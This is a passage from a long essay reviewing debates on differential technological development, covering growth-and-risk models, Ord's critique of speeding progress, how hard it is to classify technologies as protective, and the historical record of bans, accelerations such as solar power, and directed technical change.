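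International rivalry could be a failure of that kind. In an online discussion of the first version of the model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter pointed out that governments spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that this fear can persist however rich they become. So a society could care a great deal about survival and still build weapons that threaten it. Another commenter agreed and thought people were changing their beliefs too much because of a simple model.

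According to a summary of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's danger is temporary. He raises a different objection, that the first version of the argument tied risk to consumption when technology is the more plausible source of the worst risks. Later versions tie risk to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

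The model also requires that whoever controls the economy responds to danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies a similar risk equation to an economy run by AI. If the AI's values became fixed before anyone realised that consumption was increasing the risk of extinction, the AI might underestimate the danger and take no precautions, however wealthy the economy became.

### If the end comes sooner too

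The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more basic problem for the usual case for progress in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024). He imagines every kind of progress, including moral and institutional progress, happening one year earlier. Whether this would be good depends on what eventually ends human history.

Suppose that humanity has four years left, and that the quality of life in those years is 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. Now suppose that all progress happens a year sooner. If the end comes on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, people get 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. If progress itself causes the end, perhaps through a weapon that destroys everyone soon after its invention, the end also comes a year sooner. People then get 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9, because they lose the first year and gain nothing in return.

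Ord says that whether it is good to speed up progress depends on how humanity ends, so historians can show in detail how progress has improved people's lives and still not know whether speeding it up is good. He thinks economists have overlooked this because they usually assume that the future goes on forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. He does not claim that faster progress is bad.

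Ord's conclusion seems to conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's because the two arguments concern different cases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the chance that humanity survives indefinitely, which a burst of faster progress can raise if the risk is on course to fall. Ord's weapon kills everyone no matter how fast progress is, so faster progress doesn't change the probability of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would therefore call the faster progress neutral, while Ord counts the good years that people lose.

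This matters for another of Trammell's arguments, reported in *Book Review*, an online review of the paper's first version. If growth is more or less inevitable, and it either always raises risk or always lowers it, then someone who doesn't know which might as well speed it up. One reason is that in the bad case catastrophe will come eventually anyway, while in the good case speed helps. Ord's example shows that speeding up still does harm in the bad case, because it brings the catastrophe forward and people lose the time they would have had.

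The question *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, posted on a discussion site for supporters of progress called the Progress Forum, received one answer, which pointed to Aschenbrenner's work. This is a reasonable reply if most of the danger is state risk and the world is on course to become safe, but it doesn't help if the main danger is a particular invention.

Ord accepts that people could do much better by advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, which he calls differential progress. But he points out that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the rest must be even worse than advancing everything, which is uncomfortable for supporters of progress. He suspects that differential progress would mean favouring moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying science, technology and economic growth.

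### The progress movement

Jason Crawford is a leading writer in the movement that outsiders call progress studies. He explains its position in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (EA stands for effective altruism), a written debate with Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*. He calls the progress of the last few centuries the greatest thing that has ever happened to humanity, and he wants people to study what caused it so that they can keep it going and speed it up. He also believes that technological and economic progress has slowed over roughly the last fifty years, partly because much of the public no longer sees its value.

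Christiano's argument starts from a premise that Crawford doesn't share. Crawford describes himself as neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He wants to live in a world of progress, and wants the same for everyone he cares about, now or in the future. He adds that many people in the movement think nobody can predict the distant future or influence it in a controlled way. They would rather admit there are too many unknowns than attach a probability to human extinction, so they are unlikely to be persuaded by the argument that faster growth won't benefit anyone living a million years from now.

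Crawford's view of steering is closer to Bostrom's than one might expect. He says that there is "not a single dial of progress" and that people can and should influence which technologies they create. But he finds it hard to know in advance which technologies will do more harm than good, or which programmes will promote the right ones. He hears a lot of support for steering in the abstract and much less analysis of what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he warns, people who want to steer a field can easily end up calling for all of it to slow down or stop, which he thought was happening with AI.

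Collier replies that steering involves at least as much building as holding back. Her example is the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose projects include security protocols for machines that make DNA, monitoring wastewater for viruses, and ultraviolet light that kills germs. Karnofsky could not find plans of this kind in 2013, and they weaken his case for relying on general development. Crawford also praises Esvelt's analysis and supports strengthening the world's defences against pandemics and cyberattacks.

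Crawford and Christiano still disagree about how secure progress is. Crawford believes it is fragile because, for most of history, periods of invention were brief, until the Industrial Revolution began one that lasted. Christiano saw nearly continuous technological progress over the last thousand years or so, with setbacks but no apparent risk of stalling. If Crawford is right, defending progress may prevent a long stagnation, which is worth far more than getting the same inventions a year early. Ord's objection does not refute this argument, because he compares faster progress with slower progress, not with none.

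In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival with continued growth and none with permanent stagnation. A campaign that reduced the chance of permanent stagnation by one percentage point would therefore raise the chance of survival by about 0.65 points, nearly as much as moving all the world's technology ten years ahead. But the gain would be that large only if the stagnation were permanent, and past periods of stagnation ended, though some lasted for centuries.

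## Judging whether a development raises or lowers risk

Crawford complains that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will do more harm than good. This is a problem for the principle itself, because a funder who wants to put protective developments ahead of dangerous ones has to know which are which. If the funder misjudges whether a development lowers or raises risk on balance, following the principle makes a catastrophe more likely.

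People often shorten the principle to a preference for defensive technologies over offensive ones, but Nielsen doubts that the two are easy to tell apart. When he discusses disputed technologies with well-informed people, they often say the classification is obvious but disagree about whether a given technology is defensive or offensive.

### Five disputed technologies

A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. This lowers risk by deterring other countries from attacking. It also lets a government wait out a doubtful alarm, like the one Petrov faced, rather than launch its missiles before the enemy can destroy them. But the same weapons can devastate another country, and some of them would work just as well in a first strike. Nielsen thinks the net effect on risk may depend on the country's institutions, its military doctrine and its relations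 with its rivals.

Many analysts argued that the missile shield US president Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s would make nuclear war more likely, even though a shield seems more clearly defensive, since its interceptors only destroy missiles. A country that no longer feared retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and a rival that expected this might act rashly. An imperfect shield is much more useful to an attacker than to a defender. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and the shield can shoot down 90. If the rival attacks first with everything, 910 missiles get through. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the rival has only 100 left to retaliate with, and only ten of those get through.

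Brain-computer interfaces might amplify human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with very capable AI. They might also give companies, governments or hackers a way to influence or dominate the people who use them. Nielsen expects the outcome to depend on choices that developers make early, such as who owns the system, how secure it is and whether it has a single point of failure.

Sandberg thinks vaccines are clearly protective on the whole, but they also have offensive uses. A government can deny a vaccine to a group it wants to harm, or protect its own soldiers before it releases a disease. Historical accounts, some of them disputed, describe invaders who deliberately spread smallpox among native populations while relying on their own immunity. Some vaccines are risky in themselves. Sandberg mentions proposals for vaccines that would spread between animals like a virus. They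 would be a cheap way to immunise wildlife, but the methods for making them could also help someone make a weapon.

The last case is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Some people see it as protection against climate change. Alan Robock, an expert on such particles, has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of much of the world's population. Nielsen notes that Bostrom treats geoengineering as a danger in his 2019 paper. But in the sentence Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advises only against forms that would let random individuals drastically change the climate on their own. Someone could agree with that and still support a programme that many governments control jointly.

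More precise descriptions would settle much of the disagreement about geoengineering, vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, because each name covers several technologies with different effects. They would help less with the two nuclear cases. An engineer could know every detail of a missile shield and still not know whether it makes war more likely, because that depends on how a frightened rival responds.

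### Is the category still useful?

These cases make Nielsen wonder whether differential technological development is well enough defined to be a useful category. The question matters to him because funders increasingly use the idea to decide what to support, and a poor definition could lead them to create more problems than they solve. He accepts that people can often judge current technologies reasonably well, citing aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials as clearly protective. But the term is meant to help people think about the long-run effects of new technologies, where the answer is often very complicated.

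The histories of fireproofing and refrigeration support his doubt. Asbestos resists fire, and builders used it widely before people understood that its fibres cause cancer. Some early refrigerators used ammonia, which could poison people if it leaked, until manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were much safer in a kitchen. A funder at the time would have had good reason to call CFCs a protective technology. Chemists discovered only decades later that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

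Society can forgo long-range foresight and deal with problems when they are imminent. This worked tolerably well for CFCs, because the damage was gradual and governments had time to restrict them. It would not work for a technology whose first serious accident could end civilisation. The social scientist David Collingridge described a related dilemma: a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but by the time people understand its effects it is hard to change. Sandberg adds that the people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

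Nielsen doesn't offer a satisfying replacement for the category. He recommends using it cautiously, with regular re-evaluation and independent judgements from people with different backgrounds.

### Bostrom's list from 2002

These judgements can change a lot, as Bostrom's first paper on the subject shows. In it, he recommended superintelligence as one of the technologies especially worth promoting. He acknowledged that it was dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face that danger eventually. If superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, it could speed up work on defences and shorten the period in which self-copying machines existed without adequate protection. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps if it helped people create superintelligence by copying human minds into computers.

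The argument is valid, but changing one of its assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction whenever it arrives, and that dangerous nanomachines carry a 1% risk in each year without a defence against them.

| Order of arrival | Risk from superintelligence | Years without a defence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 20% | 10 | 27.6% |
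| Superintelligence first | 20% | 1 | 20.8% |
| Superintelligence first, with less time to make it safe | 30% | 1 | 30.7% |
| Superintelligence first, but it helps attackers more | 20% | 20 | 34.6% |

The second row is Bostrom's case. In the third row, superintelligence is more dangerous because it arrives before researchers know how to control it, so having to face a danger eventually is no reason to face it early. The last row reflects Nielsen's objection that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped people build weapons more than defences. Sandberg is also unsure that it would protect anyone. He notes that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, yet their inventions still surprise them and sometimes get beyond their control.

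*Differential technological development* uses survey results in a simple model to estimate how speeding up advanced AI would affect humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. It found that speeding up AI could easily reduce this exposure. But the result depended heavily on quantities that are very difficult to estimate, and other plausible estimates gave the opposite conclusion. The model therefore gives funders little guidance, although it does show which quantities are worth debating.

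Bostrom also recommended surveillance, information technology and ways of making people more intelligent. He reasoned that these would make people wiser and necessary regulations easier to enforce, and saw a strong initial case for pursuing them as vigorously as possible. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, because many people see it as a tool of tyranny. A demonstrably beneficial form of surveillance may be possible, but he considers this speculative. The disagreement is partly about which catastrophe is more likely. Surveillance could stop a terrorist who has a virus, as in Bostrom's later discussion of preventive policing, but the same surveillance could also help a dictatorship last forever.

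Nielsen suggests that the dangers people are discussing may influence what they count as protective. In 2002 the public worried a lot about nanotechnology and less about AI, so AI could look like the remedy. He suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as protective, although he has gradually come to think that using superintelligence for protection may prove essential.

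### Maxim's gun and Ufimtsev's book

Military history has some embarrassing failures of foresight. Sandberg tells how the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the gun would make war more terrible. "No, it will make war impossible," Maxim replied. Machine guns later killed soldiers in enormous numbers in the First World War.

Maxim expected the machine gun to be so destructive that nobody would dare to fight, which is also the argument for nuclear deterrence. He was wrong, but that doesn't settle whether the argument holds for nuclear weapons.

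Sandberg's other example is the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors, whose job was to spot research that could help an enemy, saw no reason to keep it secret. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design a stealth bomber.

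These two errors have different remedies. Maxim knew what his gun did but misjudged how people would respond, so he needed a better understanding of armies and governments. The Soviet censors missed the application, and might have done better by consulting more aircraft engineers.

Neither story shows how often experts are wrong. People retell such failures because they are striking, and rarely mention the many dull papers that censors correctly judged harmless. Nielsen therefore calls for more thorough historical surveys of which technologies had surprising consequences, good or bad. A useful survey would have to start from predictions that experts wrote down in advance, including the boring ones, and count how many were right.

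Even a record of how past predictions turned out would give funders only part of what they need to know. Researchers can check whether a new weapon killed many people, but they can't rerun the Cold War without second-strike forces to see whether a nuclear war would have happened. They also can't check predictions of human extinction against past cases, because there are none. A good record on car safety or industrial chemicals would be encouraging, but it would be evidence about smaller and more frequent harms.

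### When anticipation works

Sandberg concludes from these failures that foresight is often unreliable but not hopeless. It is fairly obvious that solar power is good on the whole and that a new poison that lingers in the environment is bad. He suggests three circumstances in which foresight is easier.

A technology may be dangerous because of one of its defining features. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could predict that it would be more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. If scientists deliberately make a dangerous virus spread more easily, the risk of an accident follows directly from their goal. This kind of prediction works better for the damage a technology could do than for its overall effect. Physicists could not tell from the energy released whether fear of the bomb would prevent wars.

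Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions. For example, the steadily falling cost of reading DNA makes it predictable that keeping a genome private will become almost impossible. Sandberg thinks it was similarly foreseeable that large language models would enable new kinds of scams and disinformation, because they scale up what earlier language software could do. Extrapolation fails when a small change crosses an important threshold, such as when a virus becomes just infectious enough to cause a pandemic.

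Finally, a technology may spread slowly or unevenly enough for people to observe its effects. Cars spread over decades, and engineers added seat belts, crumple zones and airbags as they learned how people died in crashes. This approach relies more on experience than foresight, and it requires that society can survive the early accidents.

Sandberg is more confident about protective technologies that act directly on the problem. For example, a method for undoing an otherwise irreversible change clearly reduces the danger from that change. He is least confident about general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects, and about cases such as human enhancement, where people disagree about what counts as an improvement. By this standard, a funder should usually trust a judgement about a vaccine more than one about a missile shield, and should be very cautious about brain-computer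 interfaces.

He also observes that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often disagree less about what would make it safer. A supporter and an opponent of commercial DNA synthesis can both want companies to check whether a customer has ordered part of a deadly virus, so a funder can pay for better screening without settling their argument.

### How many judges?

Several independent judges may spot errors that one would miss, but how they decide matters. When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, the most optimistic person's mistake is enough to make it happen. This problem is called the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose 20 funders each have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a harmful project is protective. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one funds it is about 88%.

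Sandberg points out that this becomes an advantage when the project really is protective. If each funder has only a 30% chance of recognising its value, the chance that at least one does is over 99.9%. He therefore thinks a variety of funders is good for protective technology. But this assumes that the technology does reduce risk. Having a variety of funders also makes it more likely that somebody will fund a missile shield that increases the danger of war.

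For projects that could do serious harm, the funders should compare their judgements before any of them acts. If they fund the harmful project only when a majority approves, the chance of a mistake in this example falls below one in a million. But real errors are not independent. If all 20 funders read the same books and worry about the same danger, they may all make the same mistake, as people may have done when fear of nanotechnology was fashionable.

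Nielsen wonders whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help evaluate risks. In Tomasik's essay, Shulman suggests both these markets and forecasting tournaments as ways to improve public decisions. Tomasik replies that such tools would also indirectly speed up technology, and that armies might use them in an arms race. It is therefore disputed whether the tools themselves would raise or lower risk.

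### When the cure depends on the danger

Developing a dangerous technology may be a necessary step towards protecting against it. Suppose researchers can't begin work on a vaccine until someone has made the virus, and the vaccine then takes five years. If a regulator delays the virus by ten years, the vaccine also arrives ten years later, and the world still spends five years without protection. Once the virus exists, slowing biology down makes things worse, because at half speed the vaccine takes ten years instead of five.

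Making the virus early can protect people only if somebody would otherwise make it anyway. If nobody would, the researchers have created the danger they meant to protect people from. A delay can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't bring the vaccine closer, because governments can use the time to stockpile masks and improve their monitoring.

If someone does have to make the virus, the risk depends mostly on who has it before the vaccine is ready. Suppose the chance of a release each year is 0.1% if one secure laboratory has the virus and 1% if many laboratories do. Over five years, the risk is about 0.5% in the first case and 4.9% in the second. The order Bostrom wanted for nanotechnology allows for this, because it requires the defence to come before the technology spreads widely, but not before it is invented.

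Researchers should also check whether the cure really depends on the danger. Cryptographers are already developing encryption to withstand quantum computers that nobody has built yet, which Sandberg considers a clear example of protection arriving first. In biology, he suggests working on vaccines that protect against a whole class of viruses, which may remove some of the need to create a particularly dangerous one. The claim that protection requires a dangerous experiment often comes from people who want to do the experiment, so a funder should ask somebody else as well. (Some AI safety research has a related problem, because it also makes AI systems more capable.)

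### Averages and individual projects

A funder who can't predict what a project will do may fall back on what projects of that kind usually do. Tomasik's rule of thumb against faster technology is an example. One exception to it is the internet, which made Wikipedia possible and so spread knowledge that may make people wiser. Education speeds up both wisdom and technology, so he can't easily say whether it is good or bad overall, but he thinks interdisciplinary philosophical education is probably good. He makes the same point about economic growth. Any particular policy to promote growth will favour some activities over others, so the policy's effect may be easier to judge than that of growth in general.

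How much weight the average deserves depends on how well the funder can judge the individual project. Suppose that 60% of the projects in a field increase risk and 40% reduce it. A reviewer who gets the sign right 80% of the time studies one of them and concludes that it reduces risk. The chance that it really does is

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%,

so the funder should trust the review over the average. If the reviewer is right only 55% of the time, the chance is 45%, and the project is still more likely to be harmful than helpful.

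A field's average effect can also misrepresent its typical project. If nine projects each reduce risk by one unit and a tenth increases it by 20, the field increases risk on average even though 90% of its projects reduce it. If the funder could identify the tenth project, stopping it would be better than cutting the whole field's budget.

A project may still be valuable when it is unclear whether it would raise or lower risk, since a 55% chance of a very large benefit may outweigh a 45% chance of a smaller harm. But funders usually have other options, and a grant for better protective masks is easier to defend than one for a project that could either prevent or start a war.

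### "Second-guessing"

Some people have argued that the best way to reduce the danger from a technology is to start building it sooner. *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (Haggstrom, 2014) reproduces a version of this argument from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which credits it to Drexler. According to the argument, reducing the risks of a dangerous technology X will take a long period of serious preparation. That preparation will begin only once society takes X seriously, which will happen only when a large effort to build X is under way. An effort that starts early will take longer to succeed because its tools will still be primitive, and this leaves more time to prepare. Therefore people should start building X immediately.

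The argument works with suitable numbers. Suppose that an effort to develop X begins today and takes 20 years, and that society starts preparing after five, which leaves 15 years for preparation. If the effort begins 20 years from now, better tools might allow it to succeed in ten years. If society again takes five years to notice, it has only five left to prepare. X arrives ten years earlier in the first case, but people are better prepared for it.

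The argument depends on the premise that nobody will prepare until the large effort begins. If even a small group can do useful work beforehand, it has 30 years in the second case and only 20 in the first. The argument also depends on predicting how the public will react, which is the kind of indirect effect that is hardest to judge. The effort might attract investors who want X to arrive as quickly as possible, instead of regulators who want it to be safe.

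Tomasik finds similar reasoning in Steve Grand's defence of his own attempt to build simple artificial creatures with an imagination. Grand hoped the work would make people ask difficult questions about consciousness and what it means to be alive. Tomasik replies that existing technical work is already enough to support plenty of philosophical discussion, so people who want that discussion should concentrate on philosophy.

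Tomasik and Bostrom are both sceptical of second-guessing in general. Tomasik objects that it can justify any position on the speed of a technology. Someone who wants to slow it down can say that people need time to reflect, and someone who wants to speed it up can say that people need a warning while the danger is still small. An early warning may still help, but the argument needs evidence about the particular case. Bostrom describes a related argument for welcoming small catastrophes because they might prompt people to prevent larger ones, and he calls it rather callous.

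Second-guessing can also damage public debate, because it encourages people to choose what they say for its effect instead of its truth. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's warning that trying to outwit one another wastes time and makes it harder to find out what others really think. Haggstrom shares this worry, and he had a personal reason to consider the argument, since he had worked on projects aiming to create general AI. He preferred to defend that work differently, by arguing that he could increase the share of AI researchers who care about keeping such systems under control. He admitted that he might be deluding himself.

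## Whether the order of developments can be changed

People may know that a vaccine should be developed before a virus and still be unable to bring that about. The commenter who challenged Christiano in 2014 knew of no clear case in which extra effort had changed the direction of progress for the better. Solar power is probably such a case, and governments have also held back a few weapons. But attempts to speed up or slow down a technology fail often enough that a funder needs to know when they work.

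### Why inventions arrive when they do

Nobody can change the whole order, because some technologies depend on others. Sandberg's examples are the telescope, which needs clear glass, and the telegraph, which needs electricity. People sometimes notice such a dependence long in advance. In 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine powerful enough for its weight. Dependence limits what policy can do, but governments can also use it to choose where to intervene. If they restrict uranium enrichment, for example, they delay every bomb that needs enriched uranium.

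Other inventions arrive long after people could have made them. Charles Babbage was designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s, and the workshops of his time could probably have made the parts precisely enough, but nobody had built most of his machine until 1991. According to an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, people had been weaving for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. If an invention can be delayed that long because nobody takes an interest, a funder might bring it forward by decades. But such an invention is much harder to recognise beforehand. Sometimes several inventors reach the same idea at nearly the same time, and a funder then gains very little by backing one of them.

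Technologies can also replace one another. Petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary, and relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the same job in a computer. A safe technology that arrives early may therefore remove the demand for a dangerous one, but holding back a dangerous technology achieves little if another dangerous one can take its place.

A technology that arrives early can keep its lead because it attracts investment and users. Sandberg adds that it can set the technical standard and shape the laws that later rivals have to follow. In the 1900s, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. They lost it partly because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. A modest push for electric cars at the right moment might have had a lasting effect, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

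Sandberg imagines two histories in which developments come in a safer order. In one, people invent vaccines or antibiotics before long ocean voyages begin, which prevents the pandemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come later. Chinese sources document smallpox inoculation in 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older.

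This shows that ships did not have to come before vaccines, but not that anyone in the fifteenth century could have arranged for vaccines to come first, since nobody knew what caused the diseases or expected them to spread across an ocean. Somebody would also have had to vaccinate the people of the Americas against several diseases before or soon after the first ships landed.

The other history is less convincing. In it, space rockets come before nuclear weapons, so humanity might already have settlements on other planets that could survive a nuclear war. But people have had space rockets for more than sixty years without building one, so nuclear weapons would have had to arrive much later. The rockets would also have been ready to carry the first warheads to another continent, which might have made the early nuclear years more dangerous.

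### Three kinds of protective technology

*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version of their paper, recommends advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg's chapter explains the differences.

A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented them, installation lagged for years, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often achieve little when engineers add them late.

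A defensive technology reduces the danger from another technology without modifying it. Sandberg gives seat belts and airbags as examples, though one could object that they modify the car. A vaccine is a clearer example because it leaves the virus unchanged.

A substitute technology provides the same benefits as a risky one with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

The kind of technology determines whose cooperation a funder needs. A safety technology helps only if the makers of the dangerous technology adopt it. Anyone can develop a vaccine, but it has to reach the people at risk. A substitute has to be attractive enough for customers to switch, and it won't stop people who want to cause harm, such as terrorists seeking a dangerous virus.

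Protection can be useful even when it doesn't come first. In their 2022 working paper, Sandbrink and colleagues found that the approach can still work late in the spread of a harmful technology. Clean energy, for example, became cheap only after people had been burning coal and oil for generations. But as with CFCs, this works only for harms that build up gradually.

### The record of slowing things down

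Sandberg reviews many attempts to stop or restrict a technology. These five show how much the results vary:

| Technology | What governments did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | The United States restricted exports in the 1990s | Code crossed borders easily, and the restrictions largely failed |
| Recreational drugs | Most countries banned or restricted many of them | Production and use remain widespread |
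| Blinding lasers | A 1995 protocol banned weapons designed to blind people | Interest appears low, though weapons that dazzle people exist |
| Weather modification | A 1977 convention banned severe, lasting or widespread military uses | Nobody has a militarily useful version |
| Human reproductive cloning | Most countries banned it after the cloning of Dolly the sheep | The bans appear to have held |

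Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when a single authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to do so, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. Sandberg adds that none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective.

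The three successes in the table were fairly easy. Hardly anyone wanted to clone a person, and cloud seeding had been unreliable when the American military tried it in Vietnam. The laser ban is more impressive because production of the weapons seemed imminent. The Red Cross called it the first time since 1868 that countries had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. But armies had plenty of other weapons besides blinding lasers. These cases are weak evidence about whether governments could restrain a technology that promised enormous profits or a decisive military advantage.

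AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites three harder cases. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even the research. Safety regulation has made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. During the Covid pandemic, companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to test the first vaccines, although this might have made them available more than a month sooner.

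Social norms were important in all three. If a company ignored nuclear safety rules, its chief executive's career would be over, however much money the plant made. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approvals that go wrong but give them little credit for those that go well. AI Impacts admits that these sums may overstate the temptation, because it is unclear who could have collected the money. If cheaper power mainly brings cleaner air for everyone, no company earns the full benefit.

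These cases show that society can hold back valuable technologies, but not necessarily the most dangerous ones. Trials that speed up a vaccine are protective, and many people would say the same of nuclear power because it can replace coal. Norms can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on studying geoengineering, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years.

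Restrictions usually affect researchers more than criminals. Scientists depend on grants and reputation and mostly work in the open, whereas drug traffickers are already breaking the law. According to Sandberg, drug laws greatly reduced scientific research on the drugs while criminals kept inventing new ones and better ways to smuggle them. A ban on work with a dangerous virus could have the same effect if it stops vaccine researchers but not a terrorist group.

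Acting early helps. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay based partly on the same history, argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Invention needs skilled people, capital and the prospect of legal profit, which are scarce in countries that ignore international rules. Once the invention exists, others know that it works and can copy the design.

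The record may also look worse than it is, because people remember the weapons that countries built and forget the ones they abandoned. Countries gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. Even a mistaken belief in a ban can be effective. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

### The record of speeding things up

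The usual examples of deliberate acceleration are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Sandberg thinks each probably brought its technology forward by at least a decade, but that they are poor models because both belonged to national security races and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the Manhattan Project at its peak took about 0.1% of American workers and 0.2% of the country's GDP. In an economy of $30 trillion, that share of GDP would be $60 billion a year, a budget few protective technologies will ever have.

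Solar power is a better model. Governments and companies supported it as a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because they feared that oil and coal would run out, and later because of pollution and climate change. Its price has followed "Swanson's law", the observation that solar modules become about 20% cheaper each time the total number shipped doubles. Manufacturers learn from experience, standardise their products and find better materials. Lower prices then increase sales, which lead to further price cuts.

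Solar module prices have actually fallen somewhat faster than 20% per doubling of cumulative capacity. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* shows a price of $106 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 in 2019, when it had installed about 579,000 megawatts (both prices in 2019 dollars). Capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, so the price fell by about 24% per doubling. At 20%, a watt would still have cost about a dollar in 2019. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* gives a rate of 26% for 1976 to 2025 and a price of about $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, slightly higher than a year earlier.

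These figures also suggest that outside money achieves the most when it comes early. The modules needed to double the world's installed capacity would have cost at most $32 million in 1976 and up to $220 billion in 2019. Each doubling lowered the price by a similar percentage, so early buyers had a much larger effect per dollar. But buyers in 1976 could not know that the price would keep falling for half a century.

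It is also hard to say how much of the fall came from the extra production, because other research continued at the same time and would have brought some of the improvement anyway. The history of nuclear power suggests that building more does help. According to AI Impacts, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost by a constant fraction until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

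People want electricity whether or not they worry about the climate, so solar power had customers that many protective technologies lack. A vaccine against a virus that nobody has released has no such customers, so a government or charity has to pay for it until the danger arrives.

Basic science may also take too long to produce useful technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* puts the normal gap between a scientific discovery and the resulting technology at about twenty years. A funder who expects a danger in ten years should usually fund improvements to something that already works. Sandberg similarly argues that research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves an established technology. He adds that understudied and unglamorous subjects are often good choices, because early work in a neglected area tends to produce the largest gains.

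### Directed technical change

Economists have studied how incentives affect what people invent, a topic called directed technical change. A commenter on Aird's post pointed to this research and to a well-known 2002 paper by Daron Acemoglu. The research has mostly been about wage inequality, but the commenter thought its models could apply to many questions about differential progress.

In Acemoglu's theory, companies choose the research they expect to be most profitable. They prefer to invent for large markets, because they can sell the invention to more people, and for markets in which goods are scarce and expensive, because each sale earns more. These effects often conflict, since the scarce good usually has the smaller market. The effect of market size tends to be stronger when buyers can easily replace one good with the other.

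In 2012 Acemoglu and three co-authors applied the theory to climate change. Dirty technologies start with more customers and more knowledge behind them, so companies keep improving them and the gap widens. A carbon tax and subsidies for clean research can reverse this. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million from improving a petrol engine and $30 million from improving a battery. A $25 million subsidy makes the battery more profitable. After ten years, the next improvement to the battery might earn $60 million without help, and the government could end the subsidy. In the model, a temporary policy is enough if clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes.

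The evidence supports the general idea. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in 2004 that as the American population aged, companies introduced more new drugs for the groups whose spending was growing. In a 2016 study of the car industry, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that higher fuel prices led companies to patent more clean technologies and fewer dirty ones. Companies that had long patented dirty technologies were more likely to keep doing so, as the theory predicts.

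*Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, a study of medical scanners, is closer to the subject of catastrophic risk. After some patients received too much radiation, patents for technologies that reduce this risk increased, as did applications to sell new radiation devices in the United States. Fear can therefore direct research towards safety. But in this case people had already been hurt, and inventors could sell their work to hospitals. A catastrophe that has never happened has hurt no one, and protection against it has no market unless a government promises to buy it.

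Subsidies can also move scientists between projects without creating new ones. Hiring virologists who would otherwise have made viruses more dangerous both advances vaccine research and slows the dangerous work, but hiring them from another vaccine programme may bring no net benefit.

### Protection before obstruction

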